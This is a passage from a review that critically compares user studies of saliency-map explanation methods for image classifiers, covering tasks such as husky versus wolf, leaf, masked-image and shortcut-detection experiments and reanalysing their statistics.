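Colin and colleagues first used an analysis of variance for each task to test whether the eight groups differed at all. The groups differed significantly for huskies and wolves (F(7, 234) = 9.19, p < 0.001) and for leaves (F(7, 232) = 4.29, p < 0.001), though the effect for leaves was small. They did not differ significantly for foxes (F(7, 233) = 1.26, p > 0.05), so the order of the methods in the fox column, including Grad-CAM's last place, could easily be due to chance.

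They then compared each method with the baseline, using a test that corrects for the number of comparisons. Grad-CAM (p < 0.001), Occlusion (p = 0.01) and SmoothGrad (p = 0.034) beat the baseline in the husky task. In the leaves task, the methods that beat it were the plain gradient (p = 0.004), SmoothGrad (p = 0.007) and Integrated Gradients (p = 0.03).

The asterisks make the leaf results look more clear-cut than they are. Integrated Gradients has one and Grad-CAM does not, but their average accuracies were close, at 83.4% and 82.6%. Each person answered 21 test questions, so the difference is less than a fifth of an answer per person. The top five methods for leaves differ by at most half an answer. In the husky task, by contrast, people with Grad-CAM maps got about three and a half more answers right than people with plain gradient maps.

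That husky gap also shrank with practice. After five training images, people with plain gradient maps scored 53.9%, slightly below the group without maps and 24 percentage points below the Grad-CAM group. After 15 images they scored 73.3%, and the gap to the Grad-CAM group was 11 points. Part of Grad-CAM's advantage was that people understood it almost immediately, which matters for someone who will look at a handful of maps but probably less for a developer who looks at them every day.

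Highlighting alone does not explain the benefits, since people who saw the unrelated maps did far worse in the husky task than people who saw Grad-CAM maps (58.6% against 82.5%). Colin and colleagues also conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but their data support this only weakly. Compared with people who saw no maps, those who saw the unrelated maps scored 3 points lower with huskies and wolves, 4 points lower with foxes and 1.6 points higher with leaves. Colin and colleagues report no test of these differences.

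### Which method is best?

Colin and colleagues name SmoothGrad as the most useful of the six methods because it was the only one to beat the baseline significantly in two tasks. This criterion is reasonable, but a different method ranks first under other reasonable criteria.

| Rule | Winner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Most tasks with a significant benefit | SmoothGrad | 2 of 3 |
| Highest mean utility | Grad-CAM | 1.11, against 1.09 for SmoothGrad |
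| Best average rank by accuracy | SmoothGrad | 2.7, against 3.0 for the plain gradient |
| Best result in its worst task | Plain gradient | 1.00, against 0.90 for Grad-CAM |

The average rank depends on rounding. The published utilities are rounded to two decimals, which creates some ties, and using them moves the plain gradient ahead of SmoothGrad.

Tasks that people find hard without maps can raise mean utility more, because utility is a ratio whose maximum depends on how well people do without maps. In the husky task, perfect accuracy would give a utility of 100 ÷ 61.6 = 1.62. In the leaves task it would give only 1.33, so no method could have matched Grad-CAM's husky score there. Grad-CAM would also lead on mean accuracy (72.9% against 71.5% for SmoothGrad), but again because of a single task.

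None of these rules takes time into account. In the leaf task, people with Grad-CAM maps took 155 seconds on average and reached 82.6% accuracy, while people with SmoothGrad maps took 269 seconds and reached 85.0%. Someone with thousands of images to check might well prefer Grad-CAM. Across all tasks, however, Colin and colleagues found no link between speed and usefulness.

Someone looking for models that rely on the background should use the husky column rather than the overall scores. Grad-CAM scores highest there under every rule that uses accuracy. For leaves, the data give little reason to prefer any of the top five methods.

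### Later experiments with the same protocol

Colin and colleagues designed the protocol so that other researchers could add new methods one at a time. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) added concept-based methods, which show the recurring visual patterns a network has learned as well as where they occur. Their method, CRAFT, reached utilities of 1.53 for huskies and wolves, 1.15 for leaves and 0.87 for foxes. Grad-CAM had scored 1.34 for huskies and wolves. But Fel and colleagues recruited new participants only for the concept-based methods, in groups of 22 to 32. They took the baseline and attribution scores from the earlier experiment, so any difference between the two sets of participants would look like a difference between methods.

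In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the protocol with 465 participants and a new baseline group for every task. CRAFT's utility for huskies and wolves was now 0.89, and the accuracy of people with CRAFT explanations fell from 94.5% in the earlier experiment to 60.5%. However, Geng and colleagues recruited people on a different platform, adapted the image sets, drew boxes around the concepts, and replaced the leaves with otters and beavers because the leaf data were no longer available. They were also testing their own method, which performed best. Such changes can matter a lot. In the fox task, people without any explanation predicted 85.7% of the classifier's answers, compared with 59.9% originally. A utility score from one version of the experiment is therefore a poor guide to the score in another.

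Geng and colleagues also object that earlier work with the protocol did not report checking whether the data were roughly bell-shaped, as analysis of variance assumes. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and many of their own participants came close to that limit, so they used tests based on ranks instead.

Neither experiment collected new data on the six attribution methods, so their ranking rests on the original groups of about 30 participants. Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), reprints the scores and offers two hypotheses for why maps fail in difficult cases. Models may use strategies too unlike human ones, or maps may convey too little because they show which image regions influence a model's output but not what the model detects there. After inspecting thousands of maps, Fel also recommends viewing maps from several dissimilar methods together, such as SmoothGrad and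 Grad-CAM. That advice seems sensible, but the experiment did not test combinations.

### Did the task change the ranking?

The asterisks mark only comparisons between each method and the baseline, so they don't show that Grad-CAM works for bias and the plain gradient for leaves. The published averages allow a rough test of the interaction between method and task, but this requires an estimate of how much individuals vary. In Geng and colleagues' husky task, the standard deviation within groups was 17 to 24 points, so the intervals below assume 20 points in both tasks. They also assume 30 people per group.

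| | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Interaction | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM minus plain gradient | +16.9 | −2.2 | 19.0 | 5 to 33 |
| Grad-CAM minus SmoothGrad | +8.5 | −2.4 | 10.9 | −3 to 25 |

Grad-CAM's lead over the plain gradient probably differed between the two experiments. However, this is the most striking of the 15 possible pairs of methods, and picking it after seeing the results makes the evidence look stronger than it is. For Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, the two candidates for best method, the data are compatible with no interaction between method and experiment.

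On leaves, the plain gradient led Grad-CAM by 2.2 points, but the interval runs from about 12 points ahead to 8 points behind, so the order may not have reversed. The evidence suggests that the choice between these two methods mattered more for huskies and wolves than for leaves, but it does not establish that anyone working on leaves should switch to the plain gradient.

Even a solid interaction between method and task would not show that the task was responsible, because the model, the images and the pair of classes also changed. The model alone can make a large difference. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested how well people understand the features that six vision transformers have learned. Participants saw images that strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps showing where it was active, and then clicked where they expected to find it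 in a new image. Although the heatmaps always came from the same method, the median score ranged from 71 for DINOv2, a large general-purpose model, to 86 for a conventional classifier of the same size class, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Across two parts of the study, 377 people passed the quality checks. They interpreted single features instead of predicting a model's answers, but the result makes it risky to assume that a method's usefulness carries over from one model to another.

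The same study also shows that accounting for baselines can change a ranking. In an older experiment, people had seemed to understand ResNet-50 better than a vision transformer, with 83% correct answers against 80%. When Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues replaced the informative example images with nearly uninformative ones, people still scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the transformer. The improvement over baseline was therefore larger for the transformer, at about 26 percentage points against 23.

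Colin and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the changed ranking: the features the model uses differ in size between tasks. A snowy background is large, and a coarse Grad-CAM or Occlusion map marks it well, while the noisy plain gradient breaks it up into many small spots. Leaf veins are too fine for coarse maps to pick out, but pixel-level maps can show them. The explanation fits most of the scores, but gradient times input is also a pixel-level method and came last on leaves. The researchers also proposed the explanation after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on new data. In the fox task, where no method helped, they suspect that the two species look too similar in the places the maps highlight.

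A direct test could keep one network design and one set of images, and train some copies of the network to rely on the background and others on a fine detail. Researchers would specify in advance which methods to compare, and randomly assign each participant to a method and a type of cue. The test would also need several pairs of classes for each type of cue. With only one pair, such as huskies and wolves, researchers could not tell, even with thousands of participants, whether a result was due to the type of cue or to something peculiar about that pair.

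Such a test would need more people than the original. If the standard deviation is 20 points, groups of 30 have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction only if it is about 20 points or more. Detecting an interaction of 10 points would take about 125 people for each combination of method and cue. Confirming a reversal as small as the 2.2 points on leaves would take about 1,300 people per method, which is hardly worth the effort for a difference of half a correct answer out of 21.

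## Tasks in which people see only the highlighted region

In the husky, leaf and fox experiments, participants saw whole photographs, so those who could not interpret a map could still study the image itself. Other experiments remove this option by covering all but the few percent of pixels with the highest attribution scores, then asking people what the image shows.

Differences between methods tend to be largest when people see only the highlighted region, because the map determines everything they see. If one method keeps a cat's face and another keeps a patch of carpet, two people given the same photograph see entirely different parts of it. People can ignore a poor map when the whole image is in view, which may be one reason Müller found that properties of the explanation, such as the method, had surprisingly little impact on performance across the 68 studies in the review.

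### Uncovering an image step by step

In *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, Biessmann and Refiano (2019) asked 62 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge whether faces looked angry or happy. They chose faces so that the task would require more than locating an object. For each of ten faces, participants first saw the 5% of pixels with the highest scores, then nine larger portions, up to 60%. They answered "anger", "happiness" or "I don't know" for each image. Participants saw every face with each of three methods (the plain gradient, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation and Guided Backpropagation), for a total of 300 images per person.

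Guided Backpropagation led to the highest accuracy and the plain gradient to the lowest. The gap was widest with about 15% of the pixels visible. Above 45%, people reliably recognised the emotion with every method. Each method was tested on the same ten faces, so people had often already seen a face more than half uncovered when it appeared again. The random order kept this repetition from favouring any one method, but the repetition probably made the differences between methods smaller.

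The model was right about only 59% of the faces in the collection, so Biessmann and Refiano could check what people did when it was wrong. With 6% to 19% of the pixels visible, people gave the model's wrong answer more often with Guided Backpropagation than with the other two methods. Participants saw a masked face and three buttons but not the model's answer, so they were not accepting bad advice from the model. Biessmann and Refiano conclude that intuitive explanations lead people to repeat a model's errors.

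The selected pixels may have made the face look like it showed the emotion the model wrongly predicted. But people had only two emotions to choose from, so every wrong answer about a face the model misclassified matched the model's. People also chose "I don't know" less often with Guided Backpropagation, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger experiment in *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods*. They adapted an online game in which one player uncovers parts of a picture and another guesses what it shows, using attribution maps for a ResNet-50 to determine which parts to uncover. About 3,200 crowd workers named the contents of 300 photographs of food and 950 of animals. They first saw 5% of the pixels, and more appeared after every wrong answer or "I don't know". The scores below are areas under the curve of accuracy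 against the share of pixels visible, so a score of 1 would mean that everybody named every image immediately.

| | Food | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.639 | 0.752 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.469 | 0.696 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.425 | 0.592 |
| Plain gradient | 0.396 | 0.608 |
| Pixels in random order | 0.334 | 0.354 |

Grad-CAM ranked first in both categories, but its lead over Guided Backpropagation was 0.17 for food and only 0.06 for animals. Guided Backpropagation highlights edges, and outlines may help people identify animals more than they help with food.

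Lu and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's success to its coarse grid, which reveals mostly connected patches, whereas the other methods reveal scattered pixels. If so, much of Grad-CAM's advantage comes from its resolution. The random baseline also reveals scattered pixels, so it can't be used to measure how much. A randomly placed connected patch would have been a better control for Grad-CAM.

### Why every method must reveal the same area

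A saliency map has no natural boundary, so researchers have to decide where to cut it. One obvious rule is to keep every pixel that scores at least half the maximum. But a smooth map might then keep 15% of the image, and a map with a few sharp peaks only 5%. Suppose that people recognise objects at these invented rates:

| Area visible | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 50% |
| 15% | 85% | 75% |

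Method A is 10 points better at either size. But if the rule leaves 5% of the image visible for A and 15% for B, the experiment compares A's score of 60% with B's 75%, and B appears 15 points better. Biessmann and Refiano, as well as Lu and colleagues, avoided this problem by comparing methods at the same percentage of visible pixels.

Even when every method reveals an equal area, the choice of that area can favour one method. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) introduced a method that scores connected shapes in the image instead of single pixels. In its user study, 43 people each tried to name the objects in 20 photographs, with four classes and "Not sure" as options. They saw a heatmap next to a masked image, which showed either the shape that MorphoSHAP ranked highest or the same number of pixels chosen by another method. Accuracy was 91.7% with Grad-CAM, 89.7% with MorphoSHAP,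 and 85.6% and 81.6% with two other methods that score regions.

No method could win by revealing more, but the size of MorphoSHAP's shape set the limit for all of them. Its own segment was therefore always a complete shape, while the others stopped wherever the pixel count ran out. If anything, this should have helped MorphoSHAP, and Grad-CAM still did at least as well. (Each method received roughly 215 answers, so the 2-point difference between them amounts to about four answers.)

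Accuracy differed among the four methods (analysis of variance, F = 4.4, p < 0.01). Prabhakaran and colleagues conclude that MorphoSHAP significantly improves recognition, but this test does not identify which methods differed.

Participants nevertheless preferred the new method, MorphoSHAP. After each answer, they saw the full photograph, its label and all four heatmaps, and picked the heatmap they found clearest and most accurate. They chose MorphoSHAP in 60.1% of trials and Grad-CAM in 15.2%. The method they preferred did not produce the best results, which was also true of the explanations of food in the study by Buçinca and colleagues.

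### Objects and scenes favour different methods

In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023) fixed the highlighted area at 5% and varied the type of image. They trained a ResNet-152 on a large collection of scene photographs and chose 60 pictures: 20 of lighthouses or windmills, 20 of offices or dining rooms, and 20 of deserts or wheat fields. Grad-CAM and XRAI each produced one segment per picture. Two more segments came from people in an earlier study, one based on where they had looked and the other on the area they had outlined as most relevant.

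Participants read a word such as "desert" for one second, then saw a segment and pressed a key to indicate whether the two matched. In the first experiment, with 24 people, a wrong word could name any of the other five classes. This allowed them to work by exclusion, since someone who did not recognise a dark square as a computer monitor could still be sure that it was not a desert. In the second experiment, with 24 new people, a wrong word always named the most similar class, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse. These are the error rates from the second experiment, where guessing would give 50%:

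| | Grad-CAM | XRAI | Where people looked | What people outlined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse or windmill | 15.0% | 7.5% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Office or dining room | 6.0% | 16.2% | 6.2% | 9.0% |
| Desert or wheat field | 15.0% | 19.4% | 12.9% | 10.4% |

For lighthouses and windmills, people's error rate was 15.0% with Grad-CAM and 7.5% with XRAI. For offices and dining rooms, it was 6.0% with Grad-CAM and 16.2% with XRAI. Both differences were significant, and the interaction was (15.0 − 7.5) − (6.0 − 16.2) = 17.7 percentage points. Averaged over all the images, the error rates were 12.0% for Grad-CAM and 14.4% for XRAI, which was not a significant difference. Ranking the methods by their overall error rates would therefore have hidden the reversal.

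Response times followed the same pattern. People were about 0.1 seconds slower with Grad-CAM for lighthouses and windmills, and about 0.3 seconds slower with XRAI for offices and dining rooms. For deserts and wheat fields, Grad-CAM led to significantly fewer errors than XRAI in the first experiment (11.3% compared with 17.9%) but not in the second.

This is better evidence of an interaction than the husky and leaf experiments, because only the type of image changed while the network, participants and task stayed the same.

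The segments suggest why. Grad-CAM often kept the lower part of a lighthouse or windmill and some of its surroundings, although the top distinguishes the two. In images of rooms, XRAI picked single areas with clear edges, such as chair seats, table legs and dark monitors, which could belong to many rooms. Grad-CAM tended to pick the dishes on a dining table.

On this explanation, the results also depend heavily on the choice of classes. The objects were lighthouses and windmills, and the indoor scenes were offices and dining rooms. Müller and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM might do better with objects that are recognisable from any part, and XRAI with rooms that contain a telltale object, such as a stove in a kitchen. Each participant also saw four segments of each picture. Practice may have helped more with lighthouses, whose segments looked much alike, than with offices, whose segments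 could show different things.

The ranking of the methods might also change with a larger area. Müller and colleagues tested the network on segments of up to 50% of the image. At 5%, it could not recognise any of the rooms, whichever method had chosen the segment. From about 25%, it did best with XRAI, although people had had the most trouble recognising rooms with that method. The researchers did not test the larger segments on people, so the experiment does not show whether the ranking would also change for them.

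### Naming the class that a map explains

Recognising an object is easier than telling which of two objects a map highlights. Selvaraju and colleagues tested the harder task with photographs that each contained exactly two labelled categories. They made a separate map for each category, using two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and AlexNet, and asked people which category the map showed. People were right 44.44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation, 53.33% with Deconvolution, an older, related method, and 61.23% with Guided Grad-CAM. Random guessing would give 50%.

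Guided Backpropagation ranked first with faces and second with food and animals, yet here it was no better than guessing. Its maps have sharp edges that make objects easy to recognise, but they barely change with the class.

Large differences between methods can also appear when the photograph stays visible, if people need the map to answer. Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, showed people a photograph of an animal with four maps, one for each of the four classes that a VGG-16 ranked highest. Participants had to pick the map for the animal's true class, which they could not do from the photograph alone. They succeeded 43.9% of the time with Grad-CAM, 31.7% with the plain gradient and 22.2% with Integrated Gradients, compared with 25% for guessing. Each survey had only 20 to 25 respondents.

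Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, asked a similar question about vision-language models such as CLIP. Maps for these models may highlight a dog when the user types "cat", because the lists of numbers that represent the two words overlap. Before computing the map, their technique, Orthogonal Semantic Projection, removes the part of the typed word's representation that it shares with related words.

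In their user study, 200 people each judged 30 heatmaps for photographs with at least two objects, plus one as an attention check. The typed word named one of two objects in the photograph or something absent, and participants chose between the two objects and "none of them". Participants could not tell the answer from the photograph alone, because it contained both objects.

The new technique improved accuracy significantly (F(1, 1950) = 149.8, p < 0.001), and accuracy also differed among the five existing attribution methods the researchers applied it to (F(4, 1950) = 87.1, p < 0.001). The choice of attribution method explained more than twice as much of the variation in accuracy as the technique did (about 348 versus 150, multiplying each F value by its first degrees-of-freedom value). Some of the variation among methods may come from the models, because one method explains an image generator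 and the other four explain vision-language models.

Like Prabhakaran and colleagues, Bilgiç and colleagues tested their own technique, and the two papers share an author. But comparing the same methods with and without the technique makes it easier to see what the technique adds.

### Does recognising a segment mean that the map helps?

A high score in these tasks can look like proof that a method is useful. The argument would be:

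1. People can name the object from the region that the method highlights.
2. If they can, the region contains the evidence they need.
3. Highlighting the evidence people need improves their performance when they have the full image.
4. Therefore, the method helps its users.

The experiments support the first premise for some methods and some images. The second is reasonable as long as people cannot answer by elimination. The third premise fails. Someone who has the full photograph of a lighthouse can already see its top, so a map that marks the top adds no information about what the building is. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot show whether the maps are useful. Without a map, people would see the uncovered photograph, and they would obviously do better with that than with any segment.

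People's ability to recognise an object from a segment is also not evidence of how the model works. For lighthouses and windmills, people made the fewest errors with segments that came from other people and reflected no network. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow, an accurate map uncovers snow. Participants then fail to identify the dog, and the method gets a poor score even though it revealed what a developer needs to know.

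Müller and colleagues reply that they were doing basic research into what each method selects, and that more realistic tasks can hide differences between the methods. People understand an everyday scene at a glance, so when they see the full image they may do equally well with a good map, a bad map or none. The researchers cite two earlier studies in which maps, whatever their quality, did not help people classify fully visible images.

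This is a good defence of the procedure, because a task that people can do without the map is a poor way to compare maps. But the argument is still flawed, because a difference that appears only when 95% of the image is hidden may not matter to people who can see the whole image.

The rankings may still carry over to some tasks with full images. For food images, Lu and colleagues found that Grad-CAM did better than SmoothGrad, which did better than the plain gradient. Colin and colleagues found the same order in the husky task, but not in the leaf task.

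## Detecting that a model relies on the wrong evidence

A classifier can give the right answer for the wrong reason. If every cucumber in the training photographs has the word "cucumber" printed below it, a network can score well just by recognizing the word, and it will fail once the captions are gone. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut or a spurious correlation. Ordinary test images often contain the same cue, so high accuracy does not rule out a shortcut. Deciding whether a model uses the intended feature or an accidental one is an AI-focused task. A saliency map that highlights the snow around a husky instead of the husky itself succeeds at this task if the model relied on the snow.

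### When a map can separate two kinds of evidence

A saliency map assigns scores to places, so it can separate two features only if they are in different places.

| Accidental cue | Ideal map if the model uses the cue | Ideal map if the model uses the object |
|---|---|---|
| Caption below a cucumber | Caption | Cucumber |
| Colour tint over the whole picture | Anywhere in the picture | Cucumber |
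| White fur on a dog | Dog | Dog |

The benchmark *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) adds shortcuts to pictures of clothing as a coloured square in the upper left corner, a background that correlates with the class, or a colour cast over the whole image. A good map can mark the square or the background separately from the garment. The colour cast, however, puts the cue in every pixel, including those of the garment. The map might look unusually diffuse, but nobody could tell from it that the model was relying on the tint.

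A cue that overlaps the object is even harder to detect. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that recognises white dogs more readily than others. Its maps would mark the dog, just as the maps of a classifier without this bias would. The same problem arises in face recognition. For *Do explanations expose bias?*, a study with 40 participants, Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues trained networks on data in which either the light-skinned or the dark-skinned faces appeared only from the front. Pose and skin colour are both properties of the face, so a highlighted face does not show which of them the network uses.

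### Huskies, wolves and snow

The husky and wolf test comes from the 2016 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues that introduced LIME. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten predictions from a classifier that labelled images as "wolf" or "husky". Eight predictions were correct. The two errors were a husky in snow, labelled "wolf", and a wolf without snow, labelled "husky". The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing the same images with LIME explanations.

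| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but some of it may be due to the students looking a second time, as in the lung CT study. The two errors were also clues that the classifier relied on snow, and almost half of the students had noticed the snow without any map. The study included no classifier that relied on the right evidence, so a student who had become suspicious of all classifiers would have looked just as perceptive. Colin and colleagues avoided the repetition by using separate groups, and Grad-CAM helped most in their version of the test.

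### Captions that people misjudged

Even when a cue has its own place in the image, it can be hard to judge from a saliency map how much a model relies on it. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions in the image. The caption was always correct for one network and always a random word for another. Accuracy on photographs without captions gave an approximate ground truth for how much each network relied on the captions. For cabs, the networks relied mainly on the picture, even when the captions were always correct.

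Fifty crowd workers each judged one network using maps from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. For every class and method, they saw four photographs with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. The maps correctly conveyed which was more important only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Workers were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one method led people to the right answer, the other did not, so the choice of method mattered in individual cases even though the combined result was close to chance.

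One possible reason is that letters have sharp edges, which can stand out in a fine-grained map even if the network doesn't use them. People also had to compare the influence of two features, which is harder than noticing that the caption had some influence.

A revised version of *Visual-TCAV* (2024) adds Grad-CAM to a similar test but uses the language model GPT-5 as the judge instead of people. GPT-5 chose correctly for 71.7% of the Grad-CAM maps and 65.8% of the Integrated Gradients maps, a difference of seven answers out of 120. It answered "don't know" for 15% of the Grad-CAM maps, which counted as wrong, and for none of the other maps. Excluding the "don't know" answers, it was right for 84% of the Grad-CAM maps. These figures don't measure human performance, but they show why a test should record "don't know" separately from a wrong answer.

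### Deciding whether a model is ready for sale

Developers also have to act on what they see in a map. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs with the model's labels and maps from one of three methods. They then rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings:

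| | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Model that relies on an accidental cue | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Model trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

People rejected the model trained on wrong labels mainly because they could see that its answers were wrong. They rejected a model whose last layer had been reset and one tested on unfamiliar breeds for the same reason. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people relied primarily on the model's predicted labels, but add that this may be specific to dogs, since people who cannot tell whether a label is right might pay more attention to the maps.

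A model that relies on an accidental cue can get its labels right, so the maps mattered more here. With each method, most participants reported that the map did not highlight the part they expected. Even so, their ratings varied widely, and some still recommended the model.

The medians suggest that the method made a difference. With the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the median rating was two points lower for the flawed model than for the sound one, while with Integrated Gradients it was no lower. But medians on a five-point scale from so few people are a weak basis for ranking methods. Every participant saw maps, so the study cannot show how much people would have noticed from the images and labels alone.

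Poor maps are probably not the whole explanation. In a separate test without participants, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on birds against the sky and dogs against a bamboo forest. It classified the empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, and the maps did give weight to the background.

### Checking a suspected flaw and discovering an unknown one

An engineer who suspects that a network relies on the hospital's tag in X-rays can collect tagged images and check whether the saliency maps highlight the tag. Without that suspicion, they would have to come across a tagged image, notice that the map highlights the tag, and realise that the tag has nothing to do with the disease.

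Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested both situations. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to rate whether a dog-breed classifier should be deployed. They told some participants about possible accidental cues and left the others uninformed. SmoothGrad was the only attribution method in this part of the study. The median ratings, again from 1 to 5, were:

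| | SmoothGrad | No explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model, not told | 4 | 4 |
| Sound model, told | 4 | 3 |
| Flawed model, not told | 3 | 4 |
| Flawed model, told | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad was ineffective whether or not people knew about the cues, because a median rating of 3 is not a rejection. Only a concept-based method lowered the median to 2, and only among people who knew about the cues. However, people with SmoothGrad maps rated the flawed model a point lower than people without explanations, so the maps may have raised some doubt. Knowing about the cues did not change the median rating with SmoothGrad, so the evidence that maps work better for known flaws comes from the computational part of the study.

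In that part, the researchers pasted a hospital tag onto hand X-rays of the youngest patients and compared four methods. When the tag was present, the flawed network's maps resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag, with a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. When the tag was absent, the maps could not mark it, so the researchers checked whether they differed from a sound network's maps of the same X-rays. With Guided Backpropagation, the two networks' maps were much the same (0.75). With the other methods, the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the researchers' own rule of thumb. But an engineer rarely has a sound copy of the network for comparison, and cannot tell from an unusual map of a clean X-ray that a tag is the problem.

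No method reliably showed that the network depended on background blur, even though the researchers knew what to look for. A highlighted background could mean that the network uses the blur, the scenery or the colour.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. It also evaluates the explanations by computation. A demonstration in *Introduction to Computer Vision* shows that a map can hint at a cue even when the image lacks it. A network learned to rely on a small marker in the top left corner. On images with the marker, the highest score fell inside that corner in 96% of plain gradient maps and 100% of Grad-CAM maps. On images without it, the figures were 56% and 92%. A bright patch on an empty corner might make a tester curious, but a marker that appeared in a different place each time would probably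 not produce such a patch.

### A black border, and many false alarms

The methods differ most clearly when tested on a model with a known flaw. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) trained two VGG-16 networks, one on images where only certain classes had a black border, which made the border a useful cue, and one on images that all had the border, which made it useless. Cropping the border lowered the class score by 31% on average in the first network and by 0.3% in the second, which confirmed that only the first relied on it.

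Each of the 125 participants, 25 per method, saw 14 explanations and judged for each whether the border had influenced the prediction. Every image had a border, so participants could not tell from the image alone, and 50% is a fair baseline. SHAP, one of the methods, estimates each superpixel's contribution by adding superpixels in many random orders.

| | Correct overall | Noticed the influence when there was one | Saw an influence when there was none |
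|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 74.9% | 47.4% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | – | – |
| Layer-wise Relevance Propagation | 56.6% | – | – |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7% | 53.7% | 50.3% |

The team's own method, which adds example images to the maps, reached 80.9%.

Grad-CAM helped people notice the flaw, but they also wrongly flagged nearly half of the explanations from the sound network. Suppose 10 of 100 networks rely on a border, and someone judges each from a single Grad-CAM map. At these rates, they would flag about 7 of the 10 flawed networks and 43 of the 90 sound ones, so only about one in seven flagged networks would be flawed. Anyone who plans to retrain or discard a network on this basis needs a second check, such as cropping the border and measuring how the output changes.

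Some of the false alarms came from the maps. Achtibat and colleagues occasionally saw high scores on the border for the network that did not use it. In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues also found that maps from sound networks often marked the hospital tag. Of their four methods, Guided Backpropagation was the best at marking the tag when the network used it, but also the most prone to marking it when the network did not. It would therefore score well on a test that included only flawed models. The wording of the question may also have contributed to the false alarms, since asking about a border invites people to look for one.

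Participants' confidence was not a useful warning sign. Those with Integrated Gradients maps were the most confident of all the groups, and those with Grad-CAM maps were the least confident.

### Why did Grad-CAM do better than Integrated Gradients?

The difference in accuracy was 12 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval of 4 to 20, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Both groups had the same networks and the same question, so these can't explain the difference either, but several other explanations remain.

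With its usual black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives a black border no score, as with the black beetle, even if the network relies heavily on the border. With a grey baseline, which Achtibat and colleagues used for SHAP, the border could receive a score. The result might therefore have been different with a white border or another baseline.

Resolution may also have mattered. Each cell in a VGG-16's 14×14 grid covers 16×16 pixels. A border 9 pixels wide therefore fills just over half the width of the outermost cells, and Grad-CAM can mark it as a broad band. Achtibat and colleagues describe the Integrated Gradients maps as noisy, and report that Grad-CAM scores visibly shifted from the centre to the edge when the network used the border. But SHAP also scores larger regions, and people did not do clearly better with it than with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which scores individual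 pixels. Fine maps can also locate a small cue, as the plain gradient did with the corner marker in the textbook.

The effect of a map's drawing style is hard to separate from that of its resolution. If the strongest colour is assigned to the highest score in a map, a few extreme pixels can make everything else look pale. The same Integrated Gradients scores might have been easier to read after smoothing.

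Finally, the only artefact was a border, which suited a coarse map because it covered about 15% of the image and ran along the edges, mostly away from the object. If the artefact had been a small tag right next to the object, a Grad-CAM patch might have covered both.

Researchers could separate these explanations by applying both methods at the same layer, which Achtibat and colleagues did not do, blurring the fine maps to match the coarse ones, and varying the colour, size and position of the artefact. The existing result supports using Grad-CAM over Integrated Gradients to check whether a VGG-16 relies on a black border, but it does not show that Grad-CAM is better at finding shortcuts in general.

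### Work from 2025 and 2026

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared Grad-CAM, LIME and Guided Backpropagation in a study of 166 graduates in information and communication technology. Grad-CAM improved participants' abilities the most. However, the main task was to estimate a classifier's accuracy, which people can do without identifying any accidental cue.

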